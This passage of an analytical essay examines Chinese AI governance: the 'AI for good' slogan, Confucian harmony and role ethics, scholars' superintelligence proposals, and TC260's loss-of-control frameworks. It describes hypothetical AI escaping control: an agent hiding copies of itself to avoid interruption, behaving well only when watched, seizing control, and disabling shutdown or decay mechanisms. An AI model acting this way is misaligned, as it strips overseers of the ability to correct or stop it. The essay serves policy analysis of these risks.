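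The idea also assumes that AI does what people direct it to do. Three cases show how much depends on this assumption: a terrorist group that uses AI to make a pathogen, a medical system that fails, and a capable system that pursues aims nobody gave it.

The pathogen is the easiest case, since people directed the AI to do harm and it worked as directed. It is also the one that the Global AI Governance Initiative addresses under "AI for good", where the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs included a clause against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals. The clause covers a pathogen attack, though it never mentions biology. The same section is vaguer about the six "common values of humanity" that AI should fit (peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom), since it attaches no right or institution to any of them.

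The clause's call for prudence with military AI is also weak, because a government can claim to be prudent while building nearly any weapon. The clause is therefore firmer about groups that every government already opposes than about governments themselves.

It also does not define what a developer owes the public. The next proposal in the Initiative encourages countries to open-source AI technology, and anyone who downloads an open model can steer it. Releasing a model widely counts as "for good" because more people benefit, but so could withholding it, because a terrorist might be among those people. Tencent Research Institute came closer to an answer by demanding that companies guard against misuse in the product itself, but it did not say when preventing misuse should outweigh access.

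In the case of **the medical system**, everyone means well, but the AI a hospital uses to look for tumors misses some. Lau reported that Tencent's procedure for locating colorectal polyps was 96.93 percent accurate, which means about 31 errors in every thousand judgments. "For good" can cover this problem if 善 refers to results as well as aims. Chinese easily allows that reading because 善 also means "well", as in 善用, to make good use of something. Li and Zhu ask companies to fix hallucinations, opaque algorithms and poisoned data at the technical source. But "for good" doesn't set an acceptable error rate, which has to come from medicine, where the AI's misses are compared with doctors'.

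**A system with its own aims** fits neither the pattern of misuse nor that of bad quality. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to manage its research, and the agent works out that it will get more done if nobody can interrupt it, so it hides copies of itself on other machines. Its owners wanted cures for diseases, so nobody misused it, and it is very good at its job. An engineer might well call its unintended aims a defect, which would stretch "bad quality" to cover them, but people can repair the agent only if they can still get access to it.

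A speaker who objects to this system on the basis of "AI for good" also needs the premise that people must keep the ability to redirect AI. The slogan doesn't quite imply this, because a system that people could no longer stop might still do good and so satisfy the phrase. Steering AI does require that it respond to steering, but the premise is about who steers, and the human-primacy reading of "people-centered" supplies it.

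Official texts usually state the premise of human control separately from "AI for good". The Initiative requires human control in its proposal on risk testing. In August 2026, People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* cited Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, on the need for precaution as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. It linked his view to China's belief that AI must always remain under human control, and did not mention "for good" in that passage.

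### Giving AI good aims

智能向善 could also describe AI that has good aims of its own, because "intelligence" is grammatically what moves toward the good. On this reading, the research agent clearly fails. "For good" then means value alignment, which Yang Qingfeng and his co-authors already include in their booklet on AI for good.

*推动人工智能以人为本、向上向善* (Qiushi, 2026), a commentary from the website of the Party's theoretical journal, comes close to this reading when it proposes shaping "the values of AI" with the common values of humanity. But this proposal appears in a discussion of exchange between civilizations, so the worry seems to be about AI that favors one culture. A separate passage on risk covers guarding against misuse and keeping AI safe and controllable.

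Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), two scholars at Southeast University in Nanjing, give the fullest discussion in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*. They reject the idea that AI is a neutral tool whose ethics depend entirely on the user's intentions. They think this idea explains traditional tools well but fails for systems that learn, evolve and develop unplanned abilities. Such a system carries values from its designers and training data before anyone uses it.

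They also distrust current methods of alignment. They argue that writing human values into code oversimplifies them, that values differ from place to place, and that training a system with rewards only adjusts its behavior toward a goal somebody has already set. They cite a 2025 experiment in which an apparently well-aligned model began to behave badly in general after researchers fine-tuned it on computer code. Their main fear is "reverse value alignment", in which people come to depend on AI and adopt its values. It starts when AI deceives its makers about being aligned, or when companies market untested products as ethical, and it ends with AI's way of thinking dominant even though people are still formally in charge.

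Some of their remedies are real limits. They would cap a model's size, computing power and data, restrict what it can do, and monitor how far its influence spreads. They would also build in a decay function, which lowers a system's performance over time until it stops working. This proposal is unusually concrete, but a decay function protects people only if the system cannot remove it. It therefore relies on the kind of control it is meant to secure, a problem they do not address.

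Sun and Wang's argument also fits poorly with "people-centered", the other half of the slogan. They blame human-centered thinking for part of the problem and want people to treat AI, at least in theory, as a second subject equal to humans. They conclude that the ultimate goal of AI ethics may be coexistence rather than control. "Technology toward the good" (技术向善) appears only in their abstract, as the name of the goal they hope to reach. Their paper shows that Chinese authors can discuss dangerous AI under this heading, but they derive none of their limits from it.

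### "For the positive and for good"

In his July 2026 speech, Xi replaced 智能向善 with 向上向善 ("for the positive and for good"). The added word, 向上, literally means "upward", and in everyday use it describes someone who is striving or optimistic. The new phrase drops 智能 ("intelligence"), so it no longer names any technology. The phrase's role also changed slightly, from a purpose in the Initiative to part of one guiding idea (理念), together with "people-centered", in the Chinese text of the speech in People's Daily (人民日报, 2026).

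None of the official commentaries from that summer explains what "upward" adds to "good". Qiushi's website uses the phrase to describe a direction that people must hold to more firmly the faster AI advances, and expresses the hope that AI will become a "positive energy" for human welfare and civilization. "Positive energy" is a stock official term for uplifting content and conduct. Google had used the same term in its Chinese headline in 2018.

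The explanation hardly changed when the wording did. Three days before the speech, Huan Yu Ping still used "AI for good" and explained it as openness. The article contrasted "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce resources to hoard, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as a public good. On the day of the speech, Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) explained the new phrase similarly. It said that steam engines and railways had brought colonial plunder along with wealth, and called AI a public good whose benefits everyone should share. The editorial repeated Xi's call for secure and controllable AI, but its historical lesson was about who gains from a technology rather than about losing control of it.

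Two later pieces went further. In their September dialogue, Li and Zhu explained "people-centered, for the positive and for good" as treating human beings as the end, the subject and the measure of value. They said people must keep the right to decide whether to use AI and how much. Zhu also wanted humanity to guard against AI's risks before any "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI outgrows human understanding. A right to decide whether to use AI is a form of control, and here an official newspaper derived it from the slogan. The headline still used the older wording, 智能向善. The right would do little against the runaway research agent, because that agent can run without anyone using it.

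The broadest treatment is China Central Television's (2026) *人工智能，如何向上向善？* ("How can AI be for the positive and for good?"), a state television program that covered roughly all three cases. A reporter said that governance had to keep people from using AI to do harm. She quoted the physician Ge Junbo, who said medical AI should remain an assistant because a surgeon's stitch that is one millimeter off can kill. She also reported Bengio's warning that a large-scale loss of control over AI must not happen even once, and said that nobody yet knew how to train systems that are reliably harmless and controllable. The program is good evidence that 向上向善 can cover catastrophic risk, but the warning came from Bengio, and the program did not say which part of the phrase calls for preventing that risk.

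The word 向上 ("upward") probably shifts the emphasis toward progress, if it changes anything. Canceling a dangerous project can be "for good", but it is harder to describe as "upward". This is an inference from the word's meaning, and no official has stated it.

### Does it forbid anything?

A critic could object that "for good" does not prohibit any specific act. Nearly everyone who builds AI believes that it will do good, and those who don't can still say that it will. A phrase this vague is well suited to the "ethics washing" (伦理漂洗) that Sun and Wang refer to, in which companies present a product as meeting ethical requirements that it may not meet.

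A principle like "AI for good" can justify forbidding some acts without listing them. Tencent gave a small example in a passage on "what not to do" in the announcement of its new mission. The company had introduced a system to stop children from playing too much, and it said that any of its games that failed to adopt the system would be shut down. Tencent thus presented a limit on its own profitable products as part of "tech for good". The danger was far from catastrophic, but the same reasoning would apply to a larger one.

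In the Opinions, the two general offices go much further and forbid any organization or individual to carry out scientific activities that endanger social, public, biological or ecological security, or that harm people's lives, health or dignity. Authorities can order a halt to the work, take back the funding and temporarily bar offenders from government-funded research. High-risk activities require registration. The ban on dangerous activities would cover someone who used AI to develop a pathogen, and might also cover a laboratory that did so without hostile intent.

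It is less clear how much "tech for good" (科技向善) influenced the ban. The phrase appears in the opening statement of purpose, and the ban, several sections later, does not refer to it. Deleting the phrase would leave every prohibition in place. A statement of purpose does help officials apply a rule to new cases, such as an AI laboratory that wants to train a system it may not be able to control. But the sentence containing "tech for good" also sets the goal of self-reliance in science and technology, which the laboratory could cite to justify the training. The officials would have to decide whether the training "endangers public security", which requires estimating the risk and judging how much risk is too much.

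## Harmony and Confucian ethics in Chinese writing on AI

"AI for good" leaves open what "good" means, and Chinese writers often use harmony (和 *he*, or 和谐 *hexie* in modern Chinese) to define it. In Confucian ethics, things are in harmony when they fit together while remaining different, but in politics the word can also mean order without dissent. An engineer who warns her company that its new model is dangerous adds to harmony in the Confucian sense, even though she disturbs it in the political sense.

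### Difference without sameness

In the *Analects*, Confucius says that the gentleman harmonizes without merely agreeing (和而不同), while the petty person agrees without harmonizing. In the *Zuo Commentary*, an early chronicle, the minister Yan Ying explains to his duke why agreement is not enough. He compares a courtier who approves of whatever the duke approves of to a cook who seasons water with more water, when a good soup needs different ingredients.

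The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2011), in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*, made harmony part of a Confucian ethics of technology. He took four features of harmony from the scholar Kam-por Yu. Harmony balances one thing with another, and it combines acceptance with rejection, so that people keep the sound parts of a bad proposal and object to the unsound parts of a good one. It is neither complete agreement nor unprincipled compromise. The classics illustrate this with cooking, music and health. In all three, Wong writes, each element must perform its own role, relate appropriately to the others, and not dominate them.

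The ban on domination is the most promising part for AI safety. A superintelligent system that made every important decision would violate it, even if its decisions were kind. The welfare reading of "people-centered" provides no such objection to a benevolent machine.

Human control, however, also looks like domination, since people who can switch a machine off at will have power over it. A Confucian can answer that harmony never required equality. People could lead machines as a conductor leads an orchestra, without silencing the players. But this answer assumes that people should be the ones to lead, and the ideal of harmony doesn't justify that assumption.

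The current political use of "harmony" dates from the 2000s, when the Party made a "harmonious society" one of its goals. Officials have used the word to justify removing content from the internet. Confucius distinguished harmony from sameness, which he attributed to petty people, and by his standard a society in which nobody objects has only sameness.

### The principles of 2019

Harmony came first when a national committee listed its principles for AI. On 17 June 2019, the National New Generation AI Governance Professional Committee, in *新一代人工智能治理原则*, published eight of them:

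1. harmony and friendliness
2. fairness and justice
3. inclusion and sharing
4. respect for privacy
5. safety and controllability
6. shared responsibility
7. open collaboration
8. agile governance

Under the first principle, AI should increase the common wellbeing of humanity, fit human values and ethics, and promote harmony between people and machines (人机和谐), all on the premise that society is kept safe and human rights and interests are respected. Developers should avoid misuse, and the principle prohibits abuse and malicious use. The committee did not define harmony between people and machines or say what would break it.

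The demands most relevant to dangerous AI are in the fifth and eighth principles. Under the fifth, developers should keep making systems more transparent, reliable and controllable, and build the capacity to assess and manage their safety. In the eighth, the committee called for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humans. Neither demand refers to harmony. The first principle prohibits abuse and malicious use but does not require that AI be kept under control.

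The Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and its partners had published a month earlier, use harmony differently, to describe how institutions should relate to one another. The governance article "Harmony and cooperation" calls for cooperation across disciplines, organizations and regions, partly to avoid a malicious AI race. A separate article on long-term planning encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Both documents therefore address very capable AI under a heading other than harmony.

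### Ritual and rare disasters

Wong later turned to ritual (礼, *li*), a more distinctive Confucian idea. *Why Confucianism Matters for the Ethics of Technology* argues that earlier attempts to bring Confucian values into the field had neglected it. Ritual covers both ceremonies, such as funerals, and everyday manners, such as how a host receives a guest.

Wong's manuscript of the chapter starts from the philosopher Joel Kupperman's complaint that mainstream ethics concentrated on "big moments", rare decisions with high stakes and few details, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Kupperman thought this gave people little guidance for ordinary life and left most of it outside ethics. Confucians attend to how people act as well as what they do. Confucius complained that people called it filial piety when a son merely fed his parents, although people also feed their dogs and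 horses. The difference is respect, which shows in how the son acts.

Wong concluded that an ethics of technology should address community, performance and the aesthetic. For example, carers can use the same monitoring device considerately or coldly, and an ethicist who asks only whether the device is permissible will miss the difference.

His argument draws attention away from catastrophic risk. He lists existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future, among the "rare, one-off scenarios" open to Kupperman's criticism. The description of *Dao, Harmony, and Personhood* (2021), a later version of his article on harmony, likewise contrasts a Confucian approach with "one-off judgment" and stresses social roles and everyday practices.

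But the rarity of an event is a poor measure of its importance. A pandemic that killed most people would matter even if it happened only once, and few people would be left to improve their everyday conduct afterwards. Kupperman's criticism is fair when thought experiments leave out the details, but an engineer who studies how a particular system could escape its controls has plenty of details.

A defender of ritual could reply that disasters often grow out of ordinary habits. A laboratory might keep a dangerous model contained because its staff carry out the same tedious checks every evening, including the evening before a holiday. On this view, ritual trains people to take precautions seriously even when nothing seems wrong. This is useful for safety culture, but it doesn't help staff decide which precautions to adopt.

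Wong's account of Confucianism also makes firm prohibitions difficult. He writes that Confucians focus on acquiring virtues rather than establishing universal principles, and that they judge right and wrong in concrete situations. A rule that no company may ever release a system it cannot shut down applies in every situation. Wise people might still agree on such a rule, but they would be departing from the method he describes. Wang and Wong's *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a 2021 collection, sums up the aim of Confucian ethics of technology as "harmonious technology", which is an ideal to strive for and does not mark a point at which to stop.

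### What machines could owe and be owed

Role ethics is the view that people's duties come from their roles, such as parent, teacher or minister. It rests on the Confucian account of the person. According to Wong, Confucians believe that human beings are born into a web of relationships and mature by fulfilling the duties of their roles. They also believe that a human being becomes a person through practice, not by birth or by having a fixed set of characteristics.

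AI systems already do some of the work of tutors, clerks and nurses. A role ethicist can therefore ask whether a system fulfills its role without deciding whether it is conscious. For example, a tutoring program that flatters its pupils fails as a tutor. The *Analects* also says that a gentleman helps people realize what is good in them and not what is bad. An AI laboratory assistant that followed this advice would refuse to help a terrorist make a pathogen.

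The role people give a very capable AI matters a great deal. Unlike a servant, who obeys, a Confucian minister has to protest when the ruler is wrong, and Mencius allowed some ministers to replace a bad ruler. A superintelligent system that modeled itself on such a minister might conclude that it should replace the people in charge. Anyone who wants machines to stay under human control must therefore give them a humbler role than minister, and must justify that choice by something other than the roles themselves.

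A machine may also be unable to fulfill a role at all. Confucius asked what use ritual was to a person without benevolence (仁, *ren*), the central Confucian virtue. Chen Yun, a political scientist at Fudan University, argues in *AI 时代的数智治理* (2026) that AI cannot understand benevolence because it has no body and feels no pain. Chen regards its responses as digital simulation.

One could reply that safety requires reliable conduct, not sincere feeling. A patient may not mind whether the system that checks her medicines cares about her, as long as it checks them properly. But this reply gives up much of what makes the theory Confucian, because it reduces the "role" to little more than a job description. It also doesn't address the most important case, a system that performs its role only while people are watching. A benevolent official would behave well unobserved, but if Chen is right, we can't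 have that assurance about any machine.

Role ethics leaves open what people might owe machines, since it does not tie personhood to a list of traits. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, go further in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*. They defend the theoretical possibility of conscious AI, using the functionalist view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. They then argue that humans and AI could live in a "harmonious society" of several kinds of intelligence. They base this conclusion on evolutionary theory and game theory rather than on Confucius, although the goal sounds Confucian.

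Chen Yun's article discusses both benevolence and loss of control, but its case for regulating AI does not depend on benevolence. Chen warns that people could hardly resist AI systems that became collectively self-aware and turned against them, and proposes a global committee to regulate AI. The article discusses benevolence separately, as a remedy for modern anxiety and the loss of meaning, alongside Zhuangzi, Socrates and the empty space in Chinese painting.

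### Self-awareness as danger and safeguard

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was among the first well-known Chinese thinkers to write about superintelligence as a danger. Jeff Ding, a researcher who translates Chinese writing on AI, devoted an issue of his newsletter, titled *The Bostrom of China?*, to one of Zhao's essays. The title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made superintelligence a familiar topic in the West.

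Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argues that the danger of AI will come from self-consciousness and not from capacity. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that cannot reflect on its own system works within the rules it has.
2. A machine that can reflect on its own system would know how to remake it with new rules.
3. If such a machine also invented an all-purpose language, as powerful as human natural language, it could do whatever it wanted.
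4. AI would then be a challenge to humanity.

In *人工智能的心智及其限度*, Qin Zizhong objects that Zhao only defined human self-consciousness, without showing how AI would come to have it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes his own test, based on the idea that minds follow an order of values. The test looks at how a system ranks the things it values in itself, the things it values as goals, and the relation between the two. Ranking things consistently could not be enough to pass, since a program that sorts hotels by price also does that.

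A deeper problem is that a machine may be dangerous without self-consciousness. A research agent could hide from interruption just because it has inferred that interruptions slow it down. Zhao's defenders could read "self-consciousness" as the ability to examine and rewrite one's own rules, which requires no inner experience. This reading makes the warning much more plausible and gives a regulator something to look for. But it also makes self-consciousness one more capacity, so Zhao's contrast between self-consciousness and capacity no longer holds.

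Yi Zeng's proposal rests on nearly the opposite view of self-awareness. Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on the UN's advisory body on AI. He starts from conventional concerns. In *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), a speech to a World Internet Conference seminar, he described current AI systems as information-processing systems that may fail in unpredictable ways. He complained that people manage the risks mostly by reacting to known problems. He argued that no country's AI is absolutely safe and no country can manage the risks alone, so countries should prepare together for "potential catastrophic or existential risks posed by advanced AI technologies".

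Zeng names the harm here more plainly than the Global AI Governance Initiative does. In the same speech, he mentions harmony only as "ecological harmony", one of the good things AI should promote.

In 2025 Zeng and his colleagues proposed "super co-alignment". They argued that existing alignment methods, in which people or weaker systems supervise stronger ones, may fail with a superintelligence. They therefore wanted to add alignment from within, in which the AI would develop self-awareness, reflection and empathy, and use them to infer what people intend and to care about their wellbeing. Humans and AI would adapt to each other through repeated interaction until they formed a "sustainable symbiotic society". People would keep the final decision through external oversight.

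This is close to harmony in the classical sense, since the parties remain different and each adjusts to the other. It would also require engineers to build something very like what Zhao fears, because Zhao thinks a machine with a sense of self can want things for itself. Zeng thinks a machine needs a sense of self to understand why its actions hurt others. Neither claim has been tested on a superintelligence, and engineers who guessed wrong might not be able to correct the mistake.

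The weak point of mutual alignment is the inequality between the parties. Two people of similar strength may meet in the middle, but if one is far more persuasive, the other does most of the adapting, and the result may still feel harmonious to both. This is the "reverse value alignment" that Sun and Wang feared. Zeng's answer is external oversight, with humans making the final decision. Yet his case for alignment from within began with doubts about whether people can oversee a superintelligence. The two methods could support each other while both are working, but if internal alignment failed, people would have to rely on oversight just when it is weakest.

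### Fudan's contract with superintelligence

Yang Qingfeng, whose booklet on AI for good centered on "people at ease", led a larger study for the 2026 World AI Conference, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) needs its own ethics. It builds on *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), in which Yang rejected the idea that AI develops continuously from narrow systems to superintelligence. He argued that its development breaks when AI turns from a tool into an agent, and again when it changes the conditions of human existence. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026), he answered scholars who call superintelligence a new kind of hype. He agreed that media stories about superintelligence could do harm but thought that dwelling on them would misdirect the discussion.

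The study therefore rejects the view of AI as a tool that people steer, which underlies most official explanations of "AI for good". It separates "empirical" risks, such as false information, misuse and deception, from "ontological" risks, which concern how human beings exist. It calls the second kind "spherical", borrowing from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described human life as taking place inside shared spaces, from the bubble around a mother and child to the foam of modern society. The study argues that AI creates new spaces of this kind and reshapes the people inside them.

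The study's main case is a 36-year-old American who, according to its Chinese edition, became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and killed himself two months later. His father sued Google. The study describes the relationship as a deformed bubble, in which the man had emotional needs and the chatbot could not bear the responsibilities of a relative or lover. It concludes that estimates of probability and severity cannot capture such a risk, because it develops gradually within a relationship.

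The other scenarios are set in the future. In one, humanity splits into three groups: people whose thinking AI has deeply reshaped, a priestly class of "contract watchers" who hold the cryptographic keys and may inspect the machines' underlying logic, and residents of "ecological reserves" who refuse enhancement. In another, from the paper's conclusion, people lock a superintelligence in a cage and soon find that the cage has opened or has itself become the superintelligence. If they sign a contract with it instead, they find that every line is open to reinterpretation.

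The authors choose the contract. Their most practical recommendation is a standing ethics committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, with the final say over conflicts that a machine cannot resolve. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software monitors the machine's interactions.
2. It measures "moral friction", a sign that the situation is too complex for the existing ethical settings.
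3. If friction passes a threshold, the machine stops. It marks the clashing instructions, such as "save lives" and "protect privacy", as both true and false, so that the contradiction does not spread through its reasoning.
4. The committee deliberates and decides.
5. Engineers translate the decision into a new rule for the machine.

The measure of friction compares the running model with a reference model. For each piece of input, the software calculates how badly each model predicted it, subtracts one error from the other, and adds up the differences:

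friction = sum of (error of the running model − error of the reference model)

If the running model's error is 0.5 higher for every word and the threshold is 100, the machine would stop just after 200 words. The system is meant to catch at least 90 percent of value conflicts, and the plan is to expand it worldwide within three years.

However, prediction error measures surprise, which is a doubtful sign of moral difficulty. An unusual chemical name may produce a high prediction error without raising any ethical issue, while a terrorist can ask for help in ordinary sentences that produce a low one. The stopping rule also works only if the machine cannot disable it. Sun and Wang's proposal that AI should decay over time has the same weakness.

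The study's longer-term plan includes an "ethicist AI", a counterpart to the "scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio has proposed. It would map where cultures agree and disagree, look for stable compromises, and call all parties together when the contract fails under simulated extreme conditions. Each resident of an ecological reserve and each artificial superintelligence would have one vote on changes to the contract. The study gives what it calls a cold reason for this. If votes were unequal, the contract would be a command, and a superintelligence would have no reason to obey a command that people are too weak to enforce.

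The contract has the same weakness, since people could not enforce it either. Equal votes also mean little if a superintelligence can copy itself and each copy may vote. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the promise in the study's abstract of "ensuring humanity's ultimate decision-making authority". The chapter on the committee says that its underlying logic is to treat people as ends (以人为目的), not to put them at the center (以人为中心). That would support a human veto, but the voting plan does not include one.

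Classical Chinese thought plays a small part in the argument, which depends on Sloterdijk, Hobbes's social contract, Goethe's Faust as a warning about bargains, and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame. Yang and colleagues cite two old Chinese texts near the end to show that risk grows over time. A line from the *Book of Changes* says that whoever treads on frost should expect solid ice. In a story from the *Han Feizi*, the physician Bian Que warns a marquis three times about a disease as it spreads inward from the skin. The marquis ignores him, and Bian Que leaves once the disease reaches the marrow, because it can no longer be treated.

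The paper matches each stage of the disease to a response: ethical guidance for the mildest risks, then increasingly forceful measures, and law for risks that have reached the marrow. Early treatment is good advice for AI, since a system may become harder to correct as it becomes more capable. But in the story, treatment is useless once the disease reaches the marrow, so a government that followed this scheme would bring in the law too late. Han Fei was also a Legalist, from a school that rivaled Confucianism, trusted in laws and punishments, and ridiculed Confucian scholars.

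The table puts the arguments through the four-part test.

| Argument | Harm | Reason | Ranking | Duty or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony in the 2019 principles | Abuse and malicious use, without examples | Common wellbeing of humanity | Safety of society is a "premise" | Prohibit abuse |
| Classical harmony and ritual | One party dominates the rest | People flourish through difference | Depends on the situation | Cultivate good practice |
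| Role ethics | A machine fails in its role or oversteps it | Relationships make people who they are | Role comes before performance | Refuse to assist wrongdoing |
| Zhao's warning | A machine rewrites its own rules | It could then do whatever it wanted | Not settled | Suggests a limit on self-modification |
| Zeng's proposals | Catastrophic or existential risk | Shared future of humans and AI | Progress and safety are both obligations | Research ahead of the danger, keep human oversight |
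| The Fudan contract | People lose power to superintelligence | People are ends | Stopping comes before efficiency | Halt and refer conflicts to a committee |

The arguments that deal most directly with superintelligence draw the least on Confucian thought. Zhao relies on an analysis of consciousness, Zeng on the limits of supervision, and the Fudan paper mostly on European philosophy.

### Does Confucianism explain Chinese policy?

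Some scholars nevertheless use Confucianism to explain why Chinese AI policy differs from European policy. A well-known example is *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), by Pascale Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, and Hubert Etienne. It compares the eight principles of 2019 with the seven requirements set out by the EU's expert group on AI, and explains the differences using history, opinion surveys and science fiction.

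Fung and Etienne found that the European and Chinese lists look alike, since both include fairness, privacy and safety, but have different purposes. The European requirements set limits to protect individuals from specific harms, while the Chinese principles give developers a direction and encourage them to improve society. They report that the EU requires AI to be fair and transparent, whereas under the Chinese principles developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible" and continuously improve transparency.

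They trace the European approach to the Enlightenment, Kant and the experience of totalitarianism, and the Chinese approach to Confucian ideas of virtuous government and harmony, which they describe as a balance people reach by controlling extreme passions to avoid conflict. They also point to China's greater public trust in government and its lack of a cyberpunk tradition, science fiction in which rebels fight a high-tech state. They recommend that countries adopt both sets of guidelines, because each supplies what the other lacks.

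The contrast between promoting and prohibiting is useful, but the Chinese text supports it less well than Fung and Etienne suggest. The committee's principle on fairness calls for eliminating bias and discrimination and does not contain the words "as much as possible". The principle of harmony also prohibits abuse and malicious use. The eighth principle calls for research into the risks of more advanced AI in the future, although Fung and Etienne claim that the Chinese approach is concerned with what AI is doing and not with what it might become.

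A broader objection is that explanations of this kind treat a culture as uniform. Wong thinks it may be better to speak of "many Confucianisms" than of one tradition, and the Chinese past also includes Legalists such as Han Fei, who would have written a very different list of principles. Fung and Etienne themselves mention the May Fourth Movement of 1919, whose supporters rejected Confucius in favor of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy". The Party later chose to revive Confucianism. A tradition with this history cannot shape policy in the steady way that the word "culture" implies.

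Evidence from other countries with a Confucian heritage further weakens the explanation. Fung and Etienne note that the Japanese share a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture but trust their government less than people in many EU countries trust theirs. Fung and Etienne attribute Japan's fairly optimistic view of AI, despite this lower trust, to long experience with robots in factories and health care. South Korea adopted a general AI law in December 2024, which Chen Yun counts as the second in the world after the EU's. If Confucianism favors gentle guidance over binding limits, we would expect South Korea to have been slower to adopt such a law.

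Party doctrine explains some of the text more directly. The third principle of 2019 calls on AI to promote green, coordinated, inclusive and shared development. "Green", "coordinated" and "shared" come from the "new development concepts" that the Party adopted in 2015, which also include "innovative" and "open". Fung and Etienne cite the same principle's goals of upgrading all industries and narrowing regional gaps as a sign of a collective outlook with Confucian roots. Those goals read more like economic planning, and the office in charge of carrying out the national AI plan had set up the committee that wrote the principles.

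Besides Confucius, Fung and Etienne mention central planning and the many engineers among China's leaders, and they call the country's approach to AI ethics pragmatic. Culture may also affect which words people find natural, even when it doesn't decide what the words require. "Harmony and friendliness" has no close counterpart in the European list, and it is the best evidence for a Confucian influence on the 2019 text.

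Even here, later wording suggests that the influence was shallow. When Chinese diplomats wrote the Global AI Governance Initiative, they kept the goal and premise of the harmony principle but put them under the heading "people-centered".

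## Loss of control in China's official safety frameworks

In July 2023, three months before the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's representative at the UN Security Council reportedly paired the slogan with an image of AI as a runaway horse. The image conveys speed and a helpless rider, but a horse bolts from fright and eventually tires. It also doesn't hide its strength from its owner or copy itself, the abilities that worry people about very capable AI.

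A scenario involving such abilities first appeared in a Chinese safety framework fourteen months later. The framework came from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body that works on AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. No version is binding, but together they are the most detailed official statement of which AI dangers the regulator's experts take seriously.

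### The scenario of 2024

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses both "people-centered" and "AI for good" in its opening paragraph. The same sentence says the document is meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and build agreement on preventing AI risks. The committee then sets out its principles and lists the risks without using either phrase again.

Loss of control is the last item on the list. The official English text describes a risk of AI acquiring outside resources by itself, replicating, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and "attempting to seize control from humans". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the committee wrote only that such a future could not be ruled out. That is a weaker claim than calling it a risk, though either would justify research.

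Self-awareness is an odd step in the sequence because, as the objection to Zhao Tingyang's warning showed, a machine can be dangerous without it. A reader could take the scenario to mean there is nothing to fear until machines become conscious.

The committee classed the machine takeover scenario as an "ethical risk". The item before it is the risk that AI will challenge the "traditional social order", for example by changing people's views on employment, fertility and education. Nothing indicates which of the two risks is worse. "Loss of control" also appears earlier in a much narrower sense, as one of the failures that improper use or an outside attack could cause in fields such as finance, energy and self-driving.

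The passage on weapons is more specific about how AI could cause harm. TC260 wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, synthesize, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The committee described this as a serious risk to national security, economic security and public health security, but gave no estimate of deaths.

Three of its measures are relevant to weapons. Developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of the training data, remove features that people might abuse, and improve how they trace what customers use a system for. The first could work for any model, but the other two depend on a company that runs the system and can monitor or restrict it, so they do little once someone downloads an open model and runs it themselves.

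The measures against ethical risks begin with filtering training data and verifying outputs. These steps make sense for discrimination, which is in the same group as loss of control, but they would do little to stop a system from replicating itself.

### The sudden leap of 2025

TC260 and China's computer emergency response center released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the official Science and Technology Daily, presented it as an answer to a year of rapid change in AI. The fullest English analysis is *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It notes that version 2.0 describes the first version as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which ties version 2.0 to the slogan at least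 indirectly. The analysis covers the new material on catastrophic risk without mentioning the slogan, which suggests that one can understand the risk content without it.

Version 2.0 of the framework added a first stage to the loss-of-control scenario. According to The Straits Times, it says that AI could undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power.

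The leap matters because it could outpace the "agile governance" that TC260 had promised in version 1.0, which meant following the technology closely and adjusting the rules as risks changed. This works if danger grows gradually. A laboratory that tests its model every three months for the ability to copy itself will have warning if the ability improves a little each time. But if the model goes from hopeless to expert between two tests, the laboratory will only find out afterwards. Anyone who takes the leap seriously therefore needs some precautions before there is evidence of danger.

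Version 2.0 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert interpretation later published on the CAC's website described the principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development and referred to AI "breaking loose". Sheehan and Singer quote another explainer, in which Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the attention to extreme risks among the most important updates and wrote that it brought "existential risks" from AI into policy considerations. Neither text has legal force, but both support the reading that loss of control here means more than a technical malfunction.

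The measures became more physical. A new appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the committee suggested circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when a reading passes a limit, and "one-click control", which leaves the decision to a person.

Both work better at the start of the scenario than at the end. One click stops the machines connected to the switch but not copies that a system has hidden elsewhere, and the switch is meant for a scenario that includes self-replication. People would have to use it before the system had spread, which again means noticing the danger early.

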